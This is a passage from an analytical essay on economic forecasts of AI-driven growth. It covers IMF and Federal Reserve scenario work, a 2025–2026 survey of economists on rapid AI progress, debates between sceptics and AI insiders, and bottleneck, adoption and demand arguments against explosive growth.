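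The IMF also held a workshop on 10 and 11 December 2025 with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, a University of Virginia programme that Korinek leads. After a day of talks on AI progress, growth and employment, participants spent the second day working privately through two scenarios for the world economy over the five years to about the end of 2030. Both scenarios assumed rapid progress in AI's abilities, but they differed in how fast firms adopted it. In one, regulation, infrastructure and firms' habits slowed adoption. In the other, which the organisers called "runaway diffusion", automation spread quickly through services and industry, and workers lost their jobs sooner.

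In their April 2026 account of the workshop, Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that productivity gains could be substantial on both paths but uneven within and between countries. They worry about public finances, because governments that depend on taxing wages could collect less while having to spend more on support. They also warn that share prices could outpace the productivity gains. They recommend treating AI as a "macro-critical transition" instead of an ordinary technology shock. They report that some people in the technology industry now consider 8 to 10 years a conservative estimate for human-level AI.

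The note says that bottlenecks could keep overall growth modest even if automated tasks become extremely productive, and that automating AI research could have bounded or explosive results, depending on how strong the feedback is. IMF economists have therefore encountered the argument for explosive growth much as its supporters would present it. It is less clear how many of these economists think such growth is likely. The exercise took rapid AI progress as given, so participants did not have to believe it would happen, and the note gives its authors' views, not the IMF's.

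(The note calls its slower path the "baseline scenario". This is a different thing from the IMF's baseline forecast, which makes no such assumption about AI. A reader who met the phrase out of context could easily conclude that the IMF expects transformative AI by 2030.)

The Federal Reserve has begun similar work more recently. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, described it in a speech on 16 November 2026, published as *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026). Warsh spoke throughout of "super intelligence". Rugaber (2026) explains in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that the Fed now uses this term for AI in general, not just for machines far beyond human ability, because an executive order by President Trump requires federal agencies to do so. The speech is therefore weaker evidence that the Fed is planning for transformative AI than its wording suggests.

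EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) summarises three scenarios that Warsh gave. In the first, AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and growth stays above its long-run average with nearly full employment. In the second, growth is also above average, but automation displaces workers and unemployment rises. In the third, AI disappoints investors after heavy spending, share prices fall, and the economy slows but eventually recovers without the expected productivity gains.

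The summary gives no growth rates. Growth of 4 percent a year would fit the first two scenarios as well as 15 percent would, so they may describe only a good decade. However, Warsh raised the possibility that AI could automate the creation of ideas, which matters most for explosive growth. Electricity and the internal combustion engine led to decades of further inventions, but people still had to come up with them. If AI broadens the supply of ideas, Warsh said, growth could stay substantially above its long-run average. The task-based studies mostly leave out this effect on innovation. Warsh also noted that US productivity growth has been reasonably strong in recent quarters but has not yet shown a lasting upward shift.

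Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes Warsh as calling these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and adding that the most accurate outcome is probably one the staff haven't drawn. His speech opened a conference for a Fed task force on productivity and jobs. According to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), its leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the growth theorist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. The task force is due to send its findings to the committee whose members make the Fed's growth projections, but EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026) found no date for this in the conference announcement. This work has probably had little chance to affect the committee's published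 projections so far.

### Omitted by judgement or by rule

These documents show that people at the IMF, the Federal Reserve Board and the Dallas Fed have considered that AI might transform the economy, and some have worked through the possibility in detail. This refutes the crudest version of the convention reading, which holds that institutions forecast ordinary growth because nobody there has thought of it. Anyone who cites the forecasts as evidence that short timelines are unpopular among economists can fairly point to this work. But the work appears in separate papers from the forecasts, often by different people, and the question is why so little of it is reflected in the central forecasts.

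The best evidence that a rule keeps AI's productivity gains out of central forecasts comes from the IMF. In April 2026 it published both the workshop note and an outlook whose central forecast excluded those gains. The note says there is no single "baseline" AI future that policymakers can assume. But the outlook must have a single central path, because governments and the IMF's own lending programmes need one. If IMF staff think no particular AI future is safe to assume, the easiest way to produce one path is to assume none of them.

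The October outlook's assumption that the AI boom will moderate also fits this account. Forecasters have long experience with investment booms, and they can model a slowdown in spending on chips and data centres using existing methods. They have no comparable experience with AI that automates a large share of work, so the forecast includes only the part of AI that those methods can handle.

The omission may also be a judgement based on research on AI rather than the result of a rule. The ECB, IMF and Penn Wharton estimate AI's contribution at 0.15 to 0.3 points a year. An economist who believes those estimates could reasonably leave AI out of a forecast of 2 percent, because an effect of 0.2 points is small compared with the CBO's two-thirds band for 2026, which is more than 3 points wide.

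This research mostly holds AI's capabilities fixed. An economist who leaves AI out of a baseline because the published estimates are small is judging AI as it was in 2023 or 2024, and adopting the assumption that it will not get much better. The omission can look like informed disbelief in transformative AI even if nobody involved has assessed whether it is coming. On that question, the economist's judgement deserves about as much weight as the estimates behind it, which is very little.

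Wynne and Derr, by contrast, considered the extreme paths directly and said they gave them little weight. If the people who produce the main forecasts reached the same view after examining AI progress as carefully as the IMF workshop did, the informed-disbelief reading is right about them. The scenario papers can't establish that they did, because the papers include no estimates of how likely their scenarios are. Barhoumi and colleagues call their paths "plausible", which could mean a 3 percent chance or a 30 percent one.

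## What economists predict when asked about very capable AI

The most direct test so far of the informed-disbelief reading is a survey that Karger and colleagues ran between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked economists to suppose that AI could outperform people at most kinds of work by 2030, and then to forecast US growth. The economists who answered expected growth of only about 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s.

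### The survey and its scenarios

The final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Of the economists, 43 study growth and technology, 24 study AI, and two come from a group of well-known economists that includes Nobel prize winners. The AI experts are 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers paid experts $100 an hour and gave prizes for the best written reasons, but not for accuracy.

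Respondents gave one economic forecast based on their overall view of the future and one for each of three scenarios about what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take that person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.

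In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months, and invent cancer cures tailored to a patient or new materials for storing energy. No freelance software engineer, paralegal, bookkeeper or call-centre worker can outperform AI. One AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, adapt it for film and negotiate both contracts. Other agents run the publishing company and the film studio as well as highly competent chief executives would. Robots can walk into any home in the world, make the local hot drink, wash up and fix the plumbing, faster and more reliably than most people.

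An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. Respondents forecasting for the rapid scenario therefore take very capable AI as given and judge how widely it will be adopted and how it will affect growth.

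On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the slow one 38.6 percent. The AI experts gave the rapid scenario only slightly more, 16 percent.

### What they forecast

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth, in percent.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall view | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall view | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
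|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

No group's median is close to 10 percent, let alone 30. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario with the postwar boom of 1951–1973, when US growth averaged 4.06 percent. Because the population grew faster then, they think growth per person in the rapid scenario could exceed the boom's, but it would still be within the range rich countries have experienced.

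The economists' overall forecast is about what their scenario forecasts imply. For 2025–2029, their median forecasts were 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probability they gave each scenario gives 2.5 percent. Convincing all of these economists that rapid progress was certain would raise their forecast by only 0.8 percentage points.

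The survey is good evidence that low growth forecasts can reflect a real belief about economics. The respondents had no budget to write and no rule against unusual numbers, and they still forecast ordinary growth. So it would be wrong to attribute the institutions' 2 percent entirely to convention. But the economists' 2.5 percent is about half a percentage point above most of the institutions' near-term forecasts and about a point above their long-term ones. Some of that difference may come from methods and publishing rules, or from who chose to take the survey. The difference is small compared with the gap between either forecast and double-digit growth.

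The researchers also asked for 10th and 90th percentiles, because the median doesn't show how likely economists think extreme outcomes are. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves. Under the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled forecast gives a 1.5 percent chance of growth above 10 percent a year in 2025–2029 and a 5.0 percent chance in 2045–2049. Their overall forecast gives chances of 0.0 and 0.9 percent for the same periods. The AI experts give a 10.4 percent chance for 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, about twice the economists' figure.

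Individual economists' forecasts vary more than these figures suggest. Assuming rapid AI progress, about a quarter of the economists gave at least a 10 percent chance of economic growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s, even though their central forecasts look ordinary.

### The missing years

The near-term forecast is a weaker test than it appears, because its dates don't match the scenarios'. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, so it ends almost a year before the AI has to exist. Someone who expected an economic takeoff in 2031 could, without contradiction, forecast 3 percent growth for 2025–2029.

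The forecast for the late 2040s is more informative, since firms would have had about 14 years to adopt the technology. But the researchers didn't ask about growth from 2030 to 2044, when short-timeline forecasters expect the takeoff. To project GDP, they assumed that growth changes linearly from the first forecast to the second.

Some respondents suspected that growth could be fastest between the periods the forecasts covered. One economist wrote that AI would add most to growth while firms were adopting it, so growth in 2045–2050 would be much lower if adoption peaked in 2040–2045 than if it peaked later. The economists' median forecasts would be consistent with a decade of 10 percent growth in the 2030s followed by a return to 3.5 percent, though judging by the reasons they gave, most of them probably didn't have this in mind.

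### The reasons they gave

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. One economist wrote that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, and expected AI to spread faster, but not fast enough to cause dramatic changes within five years.

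Others mentioned forces that could offset AI's gains, including trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration. Energy and chips could also run short, and power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. According to Karger and colleagues, some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

A few low forecasts came from people who expected AI to matter enormously. One economist put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 10 percent or more, and so entered growth of minus 100 percent as the 10th percentile. The same economist entered 20 percent growth for the best case, described as "material utopia for all". Respondents with high growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the obstacles. Some of them wondered whether US GDP would still be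 a relevant measure after such changes.

Many of these answers are ones an informed sceptic would give. Slow adoption and scarce electricity are specific reasons why capable AI might not raise growth much, though they may not be good enough reasons. The appeal to precedent is weaker evidence, because economists could have made it whether or not AI was about to transform the economy.

The survey is also not fully independent of the institutions' forecasts. One superforecaster, who expected growth of 1.8 percent, started from the projections of the CBO, the Federal Reserve and the OECD. As a group, the superforecasters gave historical growth trends as their main reason. If many respondents started from an official forecast or a historical average and adjusted it a little, their agreement with the institutions is only partly new evidence.

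### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree about "the AI, not about the economics." If so, economists forecast low growth mainly because they expect less progress in AI than people at AI companies do. Karger and colleagues argue against this by dividing the variance of the growth forecasts (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread) into parts.

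Forecasters can disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how it would affect growth. For example, two imaginary forecasters, Anna and Ben, might both expect growth of 4 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent if it isn't. If Anna gives rapid progress an 80 percent chance and Ben gives it 10 percent, their average forecasts are 3.6 and 2.2 percent, and the gap comes entirely from their views of AI progress. If they instead both give rapid progress a 50 percent chance and still expect 2 percent growth without it, but Anna expects 6 percent growth with it and Ben expects 2 percent, their average forecasts are 4 and 2 percent. That gap comes entirely from their views of AI's economic effects.

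Real forecasters differ in both ways, and each of them is also uncertain. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios and then split the variance of the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent |
| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent |
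| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent |
| Differences between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among economists. Of the remaining variance, disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario accounts for about 50 times as much as disagreement about AI progress.

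The 0.3 percent doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. The share is tiny because of how the calculation works. It depends on the variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the extra growth that rapid progress brings in their pooled forecast:

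variance from differing views of AI = variance of the probabilities × (extra growth)²

The published figures imply that economists expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so even large disagreements about AI can't change the growth forecasts much. Even if half of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it wouldn't happen, a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that this disagreement would account for only about 8 percent of the variance in growth forecasts. The decomposition therefore mostly restates the finding that economists expect rapid progress to add little to growth.

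The decomposition also compares economists with one another, whereas Cunningham compares economists with people inside the AI industry. If every economist gave rapid progress a 10 percent chance and every insider gave it 90 percent, a decomposition within either group would show no disagreement about AI. The researchers repeated the exercise with economists and AI experts together and got much the same result, with shares of 15.5 and 0.4 percent. But the AI experts they recruited were about as doubtful of rapid progress as the economists, so they are poor stand-ins for someone like Amodei.

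It would be better to compare an economist's beliefs with an insider's. Suppose, for illustration, that an insider gives the rapid scenario an 80 percent chance and expects it to bring 15 percent growth. The economist has the survey's average probabilities and its median growth forecasts for 2025–2029. The table shows the average growth forecast for each combination of their probabilities and growth forecasts.

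| Chance of rapid progress | Economist's view: rapid progress brings 3.3 percent growth | Insider's view: rapid progress brings 15 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Economist's 14 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Insider's 80 percent | 3.1 percent | 12.5 percent |

If the economist adopted only the insider's view of AI, the economist's growth forecast would rise by 0.6 points. Adopting only the insider's economics would raise it by 1.6 points, and adopting both would raise it by 10. If the insider gave up either belief, most of the growth in the insider's forecast would disappear. A double-digit forecast requires both beliefs in this example, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI or economics is the main source of the disagreement.

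The scenario forecasts are better evidence against Cunningham's view than the decomposition is. Economists who were told to assume the rapid scenario gave median growth forecasts of 3.3 and 3.5 percent. If they and insiders differed only about AI, those forecasts should have been close to the insiders'.

Cunningham could reply that insiders expect AI well beyond the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may miss the most extreme expectations about AI, and that respondents may have read the scenarios differently. Two respondents answering for the rapid scenario could have imagined AI with different capabilities, and under this method any resulting difference in their growth forecasts would count as a disagreement about economics.

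They think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. But this reply partly supports Cunningham, because the rapid scenario includes robots that can do housework and factory work better than most people. Someone who forecast 3.5 percent growth because they assumed robots would lag was expressing a doubt about AI.

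The problem is worse for the late 2040s. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in the following 19 years. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whatever happened by 2030, while another thought its abilities would level off somewhere. The decomposition for 2045–2049 attributes 19.4 percent of the variance to differing views of growth within a scenario, and some of that variance must come from disagreement about later AI progress.

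So Karger and colleagues are right that these economists expect little extra growth from the AI they were asked to imagine. It is still unclear how much of the wider dispute with AI insiders is about economics, because the survey included few people who share the insiders' views and no scenario as extreme as some insiders expect.

### Who answered, and what they saw

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3 percent) completed the survey. The researchers kept the 121 who met their criteria. Those who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than the economists the researchers had meant to survey, and they had published less in top journals.

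To correct for this, they gave more weight to economists from underrepresented regions and levels of experience. This lowered the median forecast for the late 2040s under the rapid scenario from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, which suggests that senior and North American economists are more conservative. Weighting can't correct for people who declined because of their views on AI. Economists who think the subject is overblown might not have wanted to spend eight hours on it, and if so, the true median would be lower still. Economists with very high expectations may have been too busy to take part, but a great many of them would have to be missing for the true median to be near 10 percent.

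The survey's design may have influenced the forecasts more than its sample did. Respondents entered their forecasts on a screen that prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues say that people may have relied on it too heavily. This matters for choosing between the two readings, because someone who sees a chart of 2 percent growth and adds a percentage point is doing roughly what the convention reading says institutions do. Hiding the chart from half of the respondents would have shown how much it affected them.

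The researchers also asked experts to check answers that looked like mistakes, including growth forecasts below minus 2 percent or above 30 percent. Explosive growth begins at 30 percent, so they asked anyone who predicted it to confirm their answer. Experts could keep their answers, and the checks had little effect overall. Together, the corrections lowered the economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 under the rapid scenario from 3.5 percent to 3.3 percent.

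Some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, but the researchers capped growth at that level in the pooled curves so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap doesn't affect the medians or the estimated chance of growth above 10 percent, but it treats 11 percent growth and 40 percent growth as the same outcome. The pooled results therefore include a probability for double-digit growth but no separate probability for explosive growth.

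### A second panel and the Clark Center polls

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, included a shorter version of the same questions. The median probability its 54 economists gave the rapid scenario was 20 percent, twice the median in the main survey. Karger and colleagues treat this as early evidence that expectations of AI progress may be speeding up, but the two surveys had different respondents, which could also explain the difference.

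The panel's economists still gave an overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth for 2025–2029. Their median forecast for the late 2040s under the rapid scenario was 4.0 percent, half a point above the main survey's. The unchanged near-term forecast is what we would expect from the earlier numbers. If rapid progress adds about one point to growth, raising its probability by 10 percentage points adds only 0.1 points to the average forecast, so economists could become much more confident that powerful AI is coming without changing their growth forecasts much.

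The panel also included 51 computer scientists. They predicted faster growth under the rapid scenario, with medians of 5.0 percent for 2025–2029 and 5.5 percent for the late 2040s, but these medians were also well below 10 percent.

The main survey recruited hardly any of the most prominent economists. The Clark Center regularly polls a panel of them and has asked whether AI will substantially increase growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain how much. These polls are weak evidence that economists have considered explosive growth and rejected it. An economist who gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance and one who gives it almost none could both answer "uncertain", and "substantially" could mean adding half a percentage point to growth or adding ten.

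### Sceptics who heard the arguments

Economists might change their minds if they spent more time with people who expect a transformation. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute that tested something similar. Despite the article's title, the first study compared AI experts with superforecasters. In the main growth survey, though, the superforecasters' answers were close to the economists', so they are a reasonable if imperfect substitute. (How accurate superforecasters have been about AI is a separate issue.)

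In 2022, the institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent. Participants then read each other's reasoning. The institute rewarded them for explaining their views clearly and for predicting the other group's answers.

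By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' was still 25 percent, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold. The article says the final gap was 12 times, perhaps from unrounded figures. Participants could earn the rewards by understanding the other group without changing their own forecasts, so the result doesn't show that they resisted an incentive to agree.

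The institute then tried a more intensive version with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either. People who have done this can hardly be called ignorant of the case for explosive growth, and in that sense the study supports the informed-disbelief reading.

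In Asterisk Magazine, a sceptic of explosive growth who has debated it for years argues that neither side changes its mind because the arguments on both sides are weak. The author's example is Jones and Tonetti's growth model, in which growth passes 20 percent and heads towards infinity under some assumptions but continues as usual under others. A reader can keep almost any prior belief by choosing assumptions that suit it. The author adds that people's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it directly about AI.

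If this is right, the sceptics' forecasts are less useful as evidence than the effort behind them suggests. Their doubts rest largely on general experience of how economies grow, and they would have had the same experience whether or not AI was about to transform growth. That experience is still some evidence against explosive growth, since no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. But short-timeline forecasters can look up the history of growth themselves, and if they have already counted it against explosive growth, they would be counting it twice if they lowered their probability again because economists are sceptical. Economists can still add specific arguments about adoption and bottlenecks.

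## Economic arguments that powerful AI would raise growth only modestly

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), an opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop, sets out many of the specific reasons economists give for expecting little growth even from very capable AI. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, who wrote the piece, are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, but they call double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

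Moll and Imas argue against Amodei's growth numbers and think 4–5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline, although they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this isn't a forecast. Their baseline is still more than twice what most institutions forecast. An economy that grows by 4.5 percent a year is 55 percent larger after a decade, compared with 20 percent at the CBO's 1.8 percent. Anyone who cites Moll and Imas in defence of the CBO's number therefore has to explain the difference.

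Moll has also bet on this view, staking $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level as of a year earlier. The comparison is with the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Moll presumably thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher, but the bet doesn't show whether Moll's figure is 15 percent or 1 percent.

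### Moll and Imas's four steps

Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent, a rate that would make us 100 times as rich after 30 years. They expect most people to arrive at lower growth rates this way.

This is a useful check on average growth but a weaker guide to growth in any one year. If growth stays at 2 percent for ten years and the economy still doubles by year 15, growth has to average 10.4 percent over the last five years. Someone who gives the modest-sounding answer "twice as rich" might therefore be predicting double-digit growth without realising it.

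Cunningham uses the same kind of calculation to argue against low forecasts. An extra 0.5 percentage points a year for 20 years makes the economy only about 10 percent larger, which seems very little for machines that can do what people do. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected rapid AI progress to add about one point a year, or 22 percent over 20 years. Such forecasts could still be right if firms are far from full adoption after 20 years or bottlenecks are severe, but a forecaster needs one of those explanations.

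**Explosive growth is possible in theory.** Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent. Normally, if the number of workers is fixed, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles the output, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines.

The growth rate of a fully automated economy depends on how much it invests. In Korinek and colleagues' model, capital is worth 3.5 years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year. With those numbers, annual growth under full automation would be the share of output invested divided by 3.5, minus 5 percentage points. Investing about a quarter of output would give 2 percent growth, and investing just over half would give 10 percent. No level of investment would give 30 percent unless machines also became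 cheaper or more productive. If they became three times as productive, investing 41 percent of output would be enough.

Some researchers think machines could improve by much more than that. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews Damon Binder, who used data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He estimates that it would double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. In the calculation above, annual doubling requires capital to be worth less than one year of output. This isn't absurd, because free labour would make machines much cheaper to build. But Binder is estimating what could happen after full automation, not when full automation will come.

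**What has to be true in practice.** Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind explosive growth and say that all of them need to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, so technology itself improves explosively.

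A list of assumptions like this can make the conclusion look less likely than it is. If each assumption had a 60 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 8 percent. But the same AI could make several of them true at once, and if they were always true or false together, the chance would be 60 percent.

The fifth assumption also seems unnecessary. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of growth models that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own, while automating research might not. Under the fourth assumption, cyber incidents would have to destroy more each year to keep growth low. A single attack that cost 5 percent of output would lower growth for one year, and growth could be higher than usual the next year as the economy recovered.

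Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders may expect too much growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, let their motives shape their reasoning, or find the mathematics of growth theory seductive. These explanations may be true, but they are useful only once we know that the insiders are wrong. Economists could equally be extrapolating from 150 years of 2 percent growth.

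### Bottlenecks

The economic argument depends mostly on the assumption about spending. As AI makes some things cheap, people may spend a growing share of their income on whatever it can't make cheap. Moll and Imas mention "messy jobs", relational goods (presumably those people value because a person provides them) and scarce physical inputs. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes a new book in which three economists argue that the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, are the most likely to survive AI.

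Conversable Economist illustrates such weak links with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. The quality of the shuttle's other parts couldn't make up for the failed seals. Jones points out that a desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2 percent.

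A small example shows how much a bottleneck limits growth. An economy has 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one on each task. The tasks are poor substitutes, so having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 here, as in Korinek and colleagues' model. With that value, output is

output = 1 ÷ (the average across tasks of 1 ÷ the amount of that task done)

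At first, each task gets one unit of work and output is 1. Then AI makes half of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks, 1 divided by the amount is zero, so the average across all tasks falls to 0.5. Output is 1 divided by that average, so it doubles. If the 50 displaced workers move to the other tasks, each of those gets two units of work, the average falls to 0.25, and output rises to four times its original level.

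The table shows what this adds to annual growth.

| | Output afterwards | If the change takes 20 years | If it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers stay where they are | 2 times | 3.5 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Displaced workers move | 4 times | 7.2 percent | 14.9 percent |

All four growth rates come from the same AI and the same bottleneck. They differ because of how quickly AI takes over the tasks and whether the displaced workers find useful work elsewhere. The lowest is near Moll and Imas's baseline once we add ordinary growth, and the highest is at the top of Amodei's range. So the claim that half of the economy will remain a bottleneck is not by itself a reason to expect low growth.

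The result also depends on how much work is left for people. If displaced workers always move, making a quarter of tasks free multiplies output by 1.8, three quarters by 16, and 90 percent by 100. This helps explain why computers did so little for growth. Conversable Economist notes that software is about 2 percent of the US economy, and making 2 percent of tasks free raises output by only 2 to 4 percent in this example. So we should expect growth to have been slow during the computer age whether or not AI will eventually do most tasks.

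Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find that growth models often predict explosive growth by default when AI can replace people on most or all tasks. This prediction holds under different assumptions about returns to scale and delays in investment. They disagree with Jones partly about how many tasks will still need people, which is as much a question about the future of AI as about economics.

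The elasticity matters just as much. In an illustrative calculation by Jones, AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. With an elasticity of 0.2, output in the example above also rises by 19 percent if the workers stay where they are, but by 138 percent if they move. With an elasticity of 0.8, output would be 16 times as large if they stay and 32 times as large if they move.

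Korinek and colleagues report that estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, and that Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume a value below 0.5. That assumption probably accounts for much of the very slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, because their historical findings are fairly encouraging about automation. They estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automating a task continues to bring gains long after the switch.

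Bottlenecks also do more to end fast growth than to prevent it from starting. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes a reviewer of Davidson's 2021 report, who notes that if productivity doubles every year for one product and never improves for another, overall growth eventually falls to zero. In the example, if AI doubles the productivity of workers on half of the tasks each year and no workers switch tasks, output grows by 33 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second, 11 percent in the third and 6 percent in the fourth. The argument is therefore strong against growth of 10 percent or more that lasts for decades, but weaker against a few years of it in the early 2030s.

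Trammell argues that GDP growth and prosperity are less connected than many people realise, because GDP measures prosperity well only under special conditions. One is that everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending among goods in the same proportions at any income. If those conditions fail badly enough, a forecast of low GDP growth could be right even if AI changed life enormously.

### Adoption and organisational change

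To rule out a burst, a sceptic needs a reason why automation would be slow, usually the diffusion lag, which is the delay before a new technology is widely used. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys from late 2025 in which 18 percent of US firms used AI. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. But a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only a few tasks and only some of the time. The researchers assume that in mid-2026 AI does about 10 percent of the work it could affect.

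Going from 10 percent to nearly all of that work could take a long time even if AI's capabilities were no longer the obstacle. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities will. They hold this view even though they consider AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, people could still do much of the work of running a company or a hospital even after AI has become superhuman at mathematics and programming.

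This is a better argument against near-term explosive growth than the one from bottlenecks, because it bears directly on timing. In the bottleneck example, a transition that takes 20 years instead of ten roughly halves the growth rate, and one that takes 40 years roughly halves it again. If displaced workers move, a 40-year transition adds only 3.5 percent a year.

The case for slow diffusion is also less certain than it sounds. Korinek and colleagues cite several historical studies of slow diffusion, but they also note that people have taken up the latest language models faster than even their most extreme scenario assumes. However, the usage data so far mostly cover individuals using chatbots, not firms redesigning their work around AI. New firms could also organize their work around AI without waiting for old ones to change, though they would still need customers, permits and buildings.

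Slow adoption of AI delays growth without necessarily reducing the total gain, so it can justify the short-term institutional forecasts much better than the low projections for the late 2040s.

### Who buys the output

Moll and Imas's third assumption is that someone buys what the machines produce. An old worry is that replacing people who rely on wages might destroy the market for the goods, because those people are also the customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas notes that every forecast in Cunningham's compendium is positive and reports finding no discussion of a collapse in demand in the papers behind them. Korinek and colleagues also leave most demand effects out of their model. Economists have mostly not tested this objection in their growth estimates, so the high estimates may be too high.

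Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) makes a newer version of this argument in a BIS paper, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*. The paper argues that automation on a very large scale would raise the share of output that goes to investment. Consumer spending would then make up a smaller share of the market, which could remove the returns that make AI innovation worthwhile.

The investment calculation above gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. Moving from 2 to 10 percent growth meant raising investment from about a quarter of output to just over half, which cuts consumption from about 75 percent of output to 48 percent. If that happened all at once, consumption would fall by more than a third. At 10 percent growth, it would return to its old level within about five years and then keep rising, unless the investment share kept climbing. But five years is a long time for investors to wait,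 and the problem would come in exactly the period when short-timeline forecasters expect growth to take off.

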